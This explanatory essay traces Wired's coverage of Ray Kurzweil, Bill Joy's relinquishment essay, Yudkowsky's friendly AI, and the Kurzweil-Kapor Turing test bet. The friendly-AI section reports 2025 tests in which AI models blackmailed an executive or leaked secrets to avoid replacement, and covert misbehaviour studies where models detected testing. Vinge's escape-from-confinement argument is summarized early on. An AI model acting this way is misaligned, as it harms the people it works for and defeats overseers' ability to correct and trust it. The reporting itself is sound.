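# Wired magazine's coverage of Ray Kurzweil and the technological singularity

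## Kurzweil's forecast and Bill Joy's alarm in 2000

Wired is an American magazine about technology and its effects on business, culture and politics. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched it in San Francisco in January 1993, and during the internet boom it became the magazine of the people building the web. From 2000 until the late 2010s, Wired and two other outlets that use its name ran essays, news reports, profiles and interviews on Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who expects machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades. He expects this to lead to the technological singularity, a point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. The most famous of these pieces, and one of the earliest, was an essay in the April 2000 issue by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy largely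 accepted Kurzweil's forecast and concluded that humanity should give up some kinds of research.

### Three outlets under one name

The publisher Condé Nast bought the magazine in 1998 but not its online business, which went to the web company Lycos. The site, Wired News, then carried the magazine's articles under contract and did its own reporting on technology and science, according to its report on its own sale (Wired News, 2006). Condé Nast bought the site in July 2006 for $25 million. CNNMoney's *Wired magazine gets wired again* (2006) remarked that many people had never realised the magazine and the site had different owners. The site's newsroom had 15 to 20 people at the time of the sale, according to Patheos' *Conde Nast buys Wired News*.

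Wired News and the magazine both appeared at wired.com in these years, but Wired News reports are not the magazine's work. The web copy of Joy (2000) ends with two copyright lines, one for Condé Nast and one for Wired Digital, which Lycos had bought. Condé Nast launched the UK edition in London in April 2009, with its own editor, David Rowan, and its own website. An earlier British version had closed in 1997.

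### Where the singularity came from

Kurzweil made his name with a reading machine for the blind and then turned to books about the future of computing. Before he used the word "singularity", the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had given it roughly its present meaning in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge took the word from a remark by John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had written down. Von Neumann thought that ever faster progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Vinge pointed out that von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman minds.

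The idea of superhuman minds came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. He argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would then design an even better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, but only if it were docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they repeat the idea.

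Vinge expected superintelligence, an intelligence well beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that governments could not stop it even if they were terrified of it, because every advance in automation gives an edge to whoever has it. He also thought confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to plan an escape. Rules strict enough to control such a mind would, in his view, make it weaker than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He listed human extinction as one possible outcome, but didn't think it was the most frightening. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence through better interfaces between people and computers would be a clearly safer path, but he finished the paper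 unsure that it was.

Like Vinge, Kurzweil expects runaway growth in intelligence, but he thinks humans will merge with machines and become their own successors, rather than be succeeded by something else. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that machines will match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s (he usually gives the year as 2029) and puts the singularity in 2045. "Unenhanced" people will be unable to keep up, but he doesn't expect people to stay unenhanced. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain to join human thought to machine thought, with the machine part doing most of the thinking by the 2030s.

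Kurzweil bases these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes it as a feedback loop. Each stage of a technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts money and effort, which speeds it up further. When one method reaches its limits, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, another takes over. He applies the same law to biological evolution, and estimates that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

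"Law" is a strong word for a pattern extrapolated from past trends. Even if computation keeps getting cheaper as the pattern predicts, that alone would not produce a mind. Kurzweil therefore also argues that brain scanning is improving just as fast, so researchers will work out the brain's methods by the mid-2020s and copy them. In his essay, Joy relies on the hardware argument and offers much less on how researchers would reproduce the brain's methods.

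### What Joy heard, and what he read

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to the day he met Kurzweil. Both had spoken at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998, and Joy was sitting in the hotel bar afterwards with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on a panel. He said that technology was going to accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but it struck him differently coming from an inventor he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of the proofs of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

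The passage that troubled Joy most was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kurzweil quotes it in his book, but readers have to turn the page to learn who wrote it. Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, and he considers two outcomes. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, until society is too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This can happen without people handing over power or machines seizing it. In the second, people keep control, but a small elite commands the large systems, and everyone else, whose labour is no longer needed, lives on at the elite's pleasure. Joy calls the killings criminally insane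 but admits to seeing some merit in the reasoning. He took to handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they turned the page.

Joy found a similar forecast in a book by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to displace humans much as North American mammals had displaced the marsupials of South America. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, what he thought of Kurzweil's scenario. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is an odd reassurance, because Kaczynski's first scenario also comes about through gradual changes that people get used to.

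The essay then largely leaves behind the slow slide into dependence on machines, which had first alarmed Joy, and turns to a different danger. Joy groups genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics together because their products, such as an engineered germ or a molecular robot, could copy themselves, while a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but these technologies would need mostly knowledge, and companies were developing them in the open for profit. Joy fears that a small group or a single person could then do what only states could do before. He imagines a madman's designer plague and "gray goo", the nanotechnologists' name for runaway replicators that consume the living world.

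### Accepting the forecast, refusing the comfort

The essay never uses the word singularity, but Joy accepts most of what Kurzweil predicts about machines. Until 1999, Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving steadily around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics then persuaded him that the improvement could continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 there would be machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough computing power for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. He expected an intelligent robot to become possible by about 2030, and said it would be only a small step from there to a robot species.

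Joy knew better than most how shaky the prospect of thinking machines was. He writes that in all his years of designing software and processors, he had never felt he was making anything that could think. He had spent twenty years just trying to make computers reliable. He concludes gloomily that people who overestimate their own designs so badly should not expect an attempt to build thinking machines to go well.

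Joy does not find Kurzweil's forecast reassuring. Kurzweil offers near immortality through uploading, the copying of a mind from the brain to a computer, but Joy thinks it far more likely that the result would not be human in any sense we understand. Kurzweil also gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and said that people always accused him of optimism. Joy compares this with the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, and finds neither encouraging. His concern is reasonable, because even Kurzweil's optimistic estimate could leave a nearly 50 percent chance that humanity does not make it through.

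Joy then considers three ways to avoid the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as the immune system against rogue replicators proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, might harm the living world they were meant to protect, and Joy doubts anyone could build them in time. He therefore settles on relinquishment, which means not developing technologies judged too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, though he doesn't name the research that should stop. His precedent is the unilateral US decision to abandon biological weapons, together with the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. This precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and went on running a large secret weapons programme. Joy concedes that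 inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies on a scale never tried before, with a real loss of privacy.

### The magazine and the website report the reaction

Markoff (2000) reported on the issue on 13 March, before most people had read it, and described Joy as breaking ranks with a habitually self-congratulatory industry. Wired printed pages of letters in its July issue. The editors' introduction to *Rants & Raves* (2000) said that the essay had struck a cultural nerve, and described the magazine as a forum that often celebrates revolutions in science but will also look at their troubling side. One reader wrote that he had been about to cancel his subscription because he was bored with dot-com billionaires, but was now reconsidering.

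Within weeks of Wired magazine publishing Joy's warning, Wired News, a separate outlet, reported that Silicon Valley was unimpressed. Joy told Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, published on 5 April, that there had been no broad outpouring of concern within the industry. Moravec said that people will turn into robots and that this is "both inevitable and desirable". The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle called relinquishment impossible, and also foolish if other countries carried on.

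Some of the best short objections are in the letters. Jim Davies, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, wrote that much AI research didn't tax the computers of the day, and that the bottleneck was understanding how intelligence works. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpted a reply in which Michael Dertouzos of MIT made a similar point, that faster chips need not become smarter. This challenges the step from computing power to intelligence, and it counts against Kurzweil as much as Joy unless the brain-scanning argument holds. It doesn't weaken the fear of engineered germs, which don't require thinking machines.

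The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the real danger was biotechnology, and he recalled that biologists had halted some of their own DNA research in 1975 and 1976 while they considered the risks. This example supports Joy's case better than the weapons treaties do, because the scientists restricted their own work in a field with obvious civilian uses. But the halt was brief and led to safety rules rather than an end to the research, which puts the biologists closer to Kurzweil's position than to Joy's.

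### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy in *Promise and Peril*, published in the trade paper Interactive Week in October. He wrote that he had helped to bring these dangers to Joy's attention, and that in debates he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He objected to how broadly Joy wanted to relinquish technology. Kaczynski would give up all modern technology, and Joy, as Kurzweil read him, would give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil would forbid particular things, such as devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked Merkle's design for a replicator that carries no copying instructions and has to fetch them from a secure central server.

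Kurzweil argued against the broad version, saying that nobody can close down nanotechnology because miniaturisation in every industry is leading to it and no single project controls it. He said a ban would deprive the sick of treatments and push the work underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people. Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death), agreed. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that the world had failed to contain even nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect.

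This argument seriously weakens Joy's case because it relies on his own premise that a handful of people with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe. If that is true, a ban must stop everyone, which would require the kind of policing that John Gilmore, cofounder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called a worldwide police state in his letter to Wired.

The same premise weakens Kurzweil's case, because terrorists will not follow ethical guidelines for nanotechnologists. He admits that Merkle's server design cannot work for natural organisms, and both he and Joy thought germs were the nearest threat. He therefore relies on defence, with the computer virus as his test case. He estimates that viruses do damage worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers, because protective software has kept up. He grants that computer viruses don't kill, and says that people would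 respond much harder to something that did. Perhaps they would, but Joy worried that shields might not be ready the first time, and deaths can't be undone the way an office restores its files from a backup.

Kurzweil says almost nothing about robots in his reply. He fairly sums up Joy's third fear, asking who could count on machines smarter than us to stay friendly, then spends the rest of the article on germs and nanobots. The question soon became known as friendly AI, and some people worked on nothing else. Kurzweil gives his own answer in the 2001 essay, where he predicts that superhuman intelligences will seem like "transcendent servants" to people who remain biological, and that the civilisation as a whole will still be human because its machines descend from human designs. Joy had been alarmed by a version of that promise when he read it in 1998.

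### The missing brakes

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that Kurzweil's hope and Joy's dread both came from looking at technology in isolation from society (Brown and Duguid, 2000). Forecasters in the 1950s expected a small nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours slowed nuclear power almost to a halt, which no one could have predicted from the physics. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers revolted a year before Joy wrote. Brown and Duguid thought it telling that the warning had appeared in Wired, for years a "cheerleader for the digital age", because people who had never wanted technology restrained were now alarmed that they could see nothing to restrain it.

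Joy wrote that we are heading into the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but Brown and Duguid's examples show that technology does not develop that way. However, their examples are technologies that large companies and governments sell or build in public, where a boycott or a regulator can influence them. Joy was concerned with small groups that don't need customers. Brown and Duguid's charge that he lets technology decide everything is also a little unfair and fits Moravec much better, because Joy thought society could still change course and complained to Chaudhry about his colleagues' fatalism.

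Brown and Duguid came closer to addressing the hard case in a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), where they argued that nothing replicates by itself. A copying organism or device depends on its surroundings, and people can change those surroundings, as they did with sanitation and quarantine. They expected early artificial replicators to be feeble and to survive only in carefully controlled conditions. This is the best answer anyone gave to gray goo. It works less well for a germ, because the surroundings a germ needs are human bodies, and they claimed only that an attack with one would probably not destroy society as a whole.

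Their treatment of robots has aged worst. They dismissed the threat, arguing that robots could not learn in any significant way and were nowhere near a five-year-old's language or common sense. That was a fair description of the machines of 2000, but machines that learn and hold a conversation are now everyday products. They also cited a poll at an MIT robotics conference, where experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. That question covered the distant future, and it's hard to see what those experts knew about it that Joy did not.

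Wired returned to Joy in December 2003, after he had left Sun, in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003). Reiss asked whether the future might need us after all, if only to write the software. Joy said that the essay's title had come from Wired and that he stood by everything he wrote. He was most interested in criticisms about what to do, which the essay had largely left out, though he thought including solutions would have made it less striking. He had since written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he no longer thought anyone needed. The second offered prescriptions, and he was holding it back because they didn't satisfy him.

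## Reports on friendly AI and the Turing test bet, 2001 and 2002

On 19 April 2001, a year after Joy's essay, Wired News published Declan McCullagh's *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001). It described the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 21-year-old researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) who was trying to make machines smarter than people safe to live with. Yudkowsky had spent eight months writing a treatise on friendly AI, his term for an AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humans. The title refers to HAL, the murderous computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*.

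### An argument and a portrait

McCullagh summarizes Yudkowsky's argument that a computer might become smart enough to harm humans, perhaps through nanotechnology or by some means nobody expects, and might then decide that it doesn't need people or want them around. Even without malice, a machine that had no use for us could be dangerous. Yudkowsky's solution was to build in unconditional friendliness as firmly as our genes are coded into us. He told McCullagh that "any damn fool" could design an AI that is friendly if nothing goes wrong, and that his own design should stay friendly even if everything goes wrong.

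Most of the article is about Yudkowsky himself, and McCullagh includes many details that make him seem amusing. Yudkowsky calls himself a genius. He skipped high school and college because he thought unfriendly AI might arrive too soon for him to have a normal adolescence. He found his life's work at eleven, on page 47 of a Vinge novel. When a company said it might shut down its advanced search software, he asked a mailing list whether anyone had tried telling the program it was about to die. The article ends with his claim that he can save the world because he is the only one who can make the effort.

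McCullagh is right to tell readers that the man who wrote these safety guidelines for superintelligence has no formal training and has written little software. But he explains too little of the treatise for readers to judge anything except the man's background.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint that day in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001). He praised the headline and the summary but told McCullagh that the article had too much about Yudkowsky himself and nothing specific about friendly AI. He would have liked a mention of "probabilistic supergoals", for example. Roughly, this means that an AI treats its highest goals as estimates that could be mistaken, which gives it a reason to accept correction. He thought even one sentence would have intrigued people: "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do."

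That sentence would have helped, because McCullagh had compared friendly AI to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. A machine that wants what such rules were meant to protect has no reason to look for a way around them, as a machine that merely obeys them might. McCullagh forwarded the complaint, with permission, to his mailing list.

### "Relatively easy to solve"

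McCullagh also asked academics, who weren't impressed. One well-known researcher, whom he doesn't name, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Yudkowsky replied in his email that the institute had never pretended to have code and was begging for the money to write some. He said that in the meantime it was doing what it could to make the singularity safer.

Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gave McCullagh a proper reason for not worrying. He said that building a system anyone could call reasonably intelligent would be enormously hard, and that friendliness would be "relatively easy to solve" by comparison. This was a sensible judgement about where researchers should spend their time in 2001, but the difficulty of building an intelligent machine doesn't make it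 any easier to give the machine good goals.

Researchers have since built systems that most people would call reasonably intelligent, but the second problem remains. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested 16 leading models from several developers in contrived office scenarios. Some models from every developer blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach their assigned goal. Direct instructions not to do these things made them rarer but didn't stop them, roughly as Yudkowsky would have predicted for rules that a machine is given but doesn't share. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

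Another experiment that year gives Halevy a little more support. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and covert misbehaviour in their tests fell about thirtyfold. Some remained, though, and the models also became more likely to detect that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. In late 2026 developers still can't reliably give a model the goals they intend, or be sure of noticing when they have failed. Everyday chatbots are mostly polite and helpful, so friendliness in the loose sense was easier to achieve than the gloomiest forecasts implied, but the unconditional friendliness Yudkowsky wanted has been difficult.

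### Yudkowsky changes sides

The article quotes one of Yudkowsky's essays: "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He adds that he doesn't know whether the singularity will improve people or take them apart for spare atoms, and that if he must choose between "Us or Them", he is with Them. McCullagh calls him an activist who is trying to speed the singularity's arrival, and Yudkowsky said that the institute's work was to create the singularity as well as predict it. McCullagh never asks how Yudkowsky's allegiance to the singularity fits with a treatise on keeping people safe.

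Yudkowsky later decided it didn't fit. In 2008 he published a series of essays about his early mistakes, including his assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right thing to do. The institute gave up trying to build an AI quickly and worked on the theory of making one safe. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI models. Two years later he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

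In his 2001 email, Yudkowsky listed government as one of the dangers and expected it to "interfere and mess up the Singularity". He now wants governments to interfere with it. He still believes, much as he did in 2001, that a machine will not be friendly unless someone makes it so, but he no longer expects anyone to manage this in time.

### Kevin Kelly's betting shop

In May 2002, the magazine published *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), which presented the first wagers of the Long Bets Foundation. In one, Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a human.

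Long Bets aims to hold people accountable for their forecasts. Anyone can challenge a prediction on a socially or scientifically important subject. The two sides then put up at least $1,000 each for at least two years and publish their reasons. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of the growth to cover its costs and gives the rest to a charity the winner chose.

Kevin Kelly, Wired's editor at large, had founded Long Bets with Stewart Brand, the creator of an early online community called the Well. Kelly also wrote the package's essay on why betting improves debate. The magazine was therefore advertising a project of one of its own editors, and it printed the web address where readers could place bets. It disclosed this in the introduction and under Kelly's essay, and the conflict doesn't seem to have favoured either bettor. Kelly, who later wrote an essay for Wired against the idea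 of superhuman AI, doesn't take sides in this one. He gets one of his historical examples backwards, because Stephen Hawking had bet that Cygnus X-1 was not a black hole, and lost.

Wired reported the stake as $10,000, but the foundation's page for the bet, *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor, 2002), lists $20,000. Long Bets accepts only even odds, so the magazine evidently printed each man's stake and the foundation lists the total. If Kurzweil wins, the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation; if Kapor wins, it goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he helped found.

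### Can a machine learn life from books?

To estimate the hardware needed, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second. This gives 20 million billion operations a second, which he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach before 2020. A Chinese supercomputer passed that figure in 2013. For the software, he again relied on brain scanning, and he said researchers had already worked out the methods of two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

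He also thought the brain's starting design must be fairly simple. He estimated that the human genome, with its repetitions removed, holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from experience, so an AI would need an education, which it could get very quickly by reading all of human literature and millions of web pages.

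Kapor didn't believe this kind of education would work. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002), he argued that people learn mainly by living in a body, with senses and feelings, and that they never write down most of what they learn this way. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack that knowledge. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he thought a smart judge would expose it by asking about ordinary human experience. He added that the brain might not be a computer at all, just as it had turned out not to be a telephone switchboard.

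The two men disagreed about whether written language contains enough of human life for a machine to imitate a person. Kurzweil granted that emotion would be the hardest part, and said that reacting to it convincingly was the whole point of the test. He also claimed that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence.

The magazine printed only a paragraph from each man, about whether a machine could imitate a person. It left out the part of Kurzweil's argument that matters most for the singularity. On the foundation's page, he writes that a machine which reaches human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", because it can think faster and share what it knows instantly. Elsewhere in the package, the astrophysicist Martin Rees raised the danger that had worried Joy, but in connection with biology. He offered to bet that bioterror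 or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020.

### The small print

Wired mentioned few of the conditions. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the full rules, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or someone he names, Kapor or someone he names, and a third person with a middle position. The committee chooses three judges and three human "foils", who must be strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories. A session has at least three trials, though Kurzweil left open how to combine their results.

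To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

The second condition stops a machine from passing just because generous judges call everyone human. It is also stricter than it looks, because four candidates can't all finish in the top half. Even a machine that nobody could tell from the foils would have only somewhat better than an even chance of meeting it in any one trial.

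### What happened in San Diego

In May 2026, two cognitive scientists published the best evidence so far on the question, based on work at the University of California San Diego. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, then decide which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part across three experiments. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time.

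| System | Length of chat | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |

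The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the models received only some background information and an instruction to seem human in a Turing test. The 73 percent figure comes entirely from the five-minute chats. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time of the longer experiment, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, mentions the 15-minute chats but not the change of model, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-4.5 had passed both tests.

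These results count against Kapor's main argument. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to catch a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models were trained on so much text about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Kapor had said a computer would give itself away by what it didn't know, but interrogators did well when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI should. They also did well when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

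Kurzweil's arguments have held up better, though not on every point. He was right that a machine could learn to sound human largely by reading. But developers built language models without scanning brains and copying their methods region by region, the approach whose timing he thought he could predict.

The critic Gary Marcus was not persuaded by an earlier version of the study, which had only the five-minute chats. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he wrote that fooling people briefly doesn't mean "you could fool a trained judge for hours", and that the test measures gullibility rather than intelligence. He also noted that ELIZA had beaten ChatGPT without the persona. This is true only of the older GPT-4o, and the difference, 23 percent for ELIZA to 21 for GPT-4o, is too small to be meaningful. The 15-minute experiment partly answers his complaint about time, but his point about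 intelligence is stronger. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, so a win is weak evidence of the human-level intelligence that Kurzweil thought the test would require.

Jones told UC San Diego that the test is a game about lying, and that the models seem to be really good at it. An unfriendly model would therefore have the skill to hide its unfriendliness. But the lying isn't evidence that these models are unfriendly in Yudkowsky's sense, because the experimenters had told them to lie.

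### Still open

The study doesn't settle the bet. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as the longest chats in San Diego, and wouldn't have to split their attention between two conversations. A committee would also choose the judges, whereas the study used students and paid volunteers. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting an hour or more, or using experts, might be harder for the models.

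In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not accept that this had won him the bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

Neither man is reported to have conceded since, and the bet appears to be still open in December 2026. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an 85 percent chance of a pass in answer to a question that Barnett (2020) wrote about the bet. Forecasters answering a related question there expected an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test with informed judges in May 2029, a few months before Kurzweil's deadline. Under the rules, Kurzweil can call for a test at any time before then if he finds the money to run it.

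## The 2008 profile of Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly's objections

Wired published its profile of Kurzweil online on 24 March 2008, when he had 21 years left to win his bet with Kapor and 37 years until the date he had set for the singularity. *Futurist Ray Kurzweil Pulls Out All the Stops (and Pills)* (Wolf, 2008) is largely about how he planned to live to see both dates. It introduces him as a 60-year-old who plans to be at most 40 when the singularity comes.

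### Two hundred pills a day

Kurzweil took between 180 and 210 vitamin and mineral supplements a day and paid someone to sort them. He also spent one day a week at a clinic, getting intravenous treatments meant to slow ageing. His father had died of heart disease at 58, and doctors had found early signs of diabetes in Kurzweil when he was 35. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Kushner traces Kurzweil's whole pursuit of the singularity to his father, whose letters, music and bills Kurzweil keeps at home in 50 boxes.

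Kurzweil developed his life-extension programme with Terry Grossman, a doctor who ran a longevity clinic near Denver. They call its three stages bridges. The first is diet, exercise and supplements, to keep a person healthy until medicine improves. The second is the improved medicine, which should slow or repair ageing. The third is technology that frees people from the body's limits, first with tiny robots that maintain the body and eventually through uploading. Each stage only has to keep a person alive until the next becomes available.

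The plan therefore depends heavily on the second bridge. At some point, medicine must add more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. American life expectancy was about 78 when Wolf wrote and about 79 in 2024. This national average shows no sign of a breakthrough so far, though it can't rule out a sudden one. The evidence for the first bridge is also thin. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on prevention, found too little evidence to say whether most vitamins and minerals prevent heart disease or cancer, and advised against taking two of them for that purpose.

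Writers disagree about the number of pills Kurzweil took. Kevin Kelly put it at 250 later in 2008, Kushner counted 150 when Kurzweil was 61, and according to a September 2022 blog post, he had cut down to 90. Kushner also reports that Kurzweil sold his own line of supplements. Wolf leaves this out, though readers should know it about a man recommending supplements.

For most of the profile, Wolf reports Kurzweil's beliefs without arguing with them, including the claim that the singularity will make people immortal rather than destroy them. He also mentions a meeting to plan a singularity university. With some irony, he compares dying just before the singularity to being the last soldier shot before the armistice. But eight years after Joy's essay in the same magazine, Wolf discusses AI as a danger in only a few sentences near the beginning. He explains there that Vinge expected superintelligent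 machines to direct their own evolution while humans became bystanders. He then turns to Kurzweil's happier version, in which AI starts as an addition to human brains, and keeps to that version.

Wired had shown enthusiasm for living forever before the 2008 profile. Its January 2000 issue, three months before Joy's, had the theme "The Future Gets Fun Again" and included Brian Alexander's *Don't Die, Stay Pretty*, which reported on a conference of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group. Burch (1999), the institute's vice president, was delighted, and told a mailing list that the magazine had "gone over the top" in promoting an extropian view of the future. But the editors printed something more sober alongside both Alexander's article and Wolf's profile. Alexander's article had a sidebar called "Immortality Reality Check", quoted by Fabulich (1999), which sorted the experts into "Forget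 It", "Could Be" and "Can Do". Wolf's profile had a companion piece called *Never Mind the Singularity, Here's the Science*.

### Twenty doublings

Wolf presents Kurzweil's case for the date as very simple arithmetic, based on the claim that knowledge doubles every year and on Kurzweil's estimate of how much computing a brain does.

If computers must become *R* times as powerful, their power must double log₂ *R* times, and the wait is that number multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

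| Gain still needed | Doublings | Wait at one doubling a year | Wait at one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million times | 20 | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion times | 30 | 30 years | 60 years |

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but if computers double in power every year, an underestimate of that size would delay his predicted date by only 3.3 years. A thousandfold underestimate would delay it by ten years. The growth rate matters much more. Joy's forecast of a millionfold gain between 2000 and 2030 implies a doubling every 18 months. The same gain would take 20 years if power doubled every year and 40 years if it doubled every two.

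Joy's critics pointed out in 2000 that repeatedly doubling a computer's speed does not make it intelligent. But computing power mattered more than they expected. Deep learning, or machine learning with many-layered neural networks, grew out of decades-old ideas that began to work well once researchers had enough data and fast enough chips. Researchers learned this by experiment, and Kurzweil could not have deduced it from a graph of chip prices.

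In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, objected to extending the curve of computing power to any other field. He argued that computing power had doubled so regularly partly because chip makers adopted the trend as their plan and spent vast sums to keep to it, while brain science has no such plan. The rate at which people could send data from brain to computer rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected it to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this absurd because sending each bit took great concentration.

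In 2023, two Californian teams decoded the brain signals of paralysed people at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary speech. The enthusiasts were too optimistic about the date, but closer than Nordmann would have guessed.

### What is a year?

Wolf challenged Kurzweil most directly on the use of the year as a unit. A year is the time the Earth takes to go round the sun, which makes it an odd unit for a law that should hold wherever there is intelligence. Wolf told Kurzweil that "doubling every year" made the theory sound like a wish. Kurzweil replied that the year was shorthand and that the real equation was more complicated.

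Wolf's objection fails mathematically. Doubling every year is the same as growing by 5.9 percent a month, about a thousandfold a decade, or 3.7-fold per Martian year. Physicists give the half-life of carbon-14 in years, and that doesn't make it wishful thinking. But carbon-14 decays at a constant rate, while Kurzweil has a curve fitted to the past and needs a reason to expect its rate to hold.

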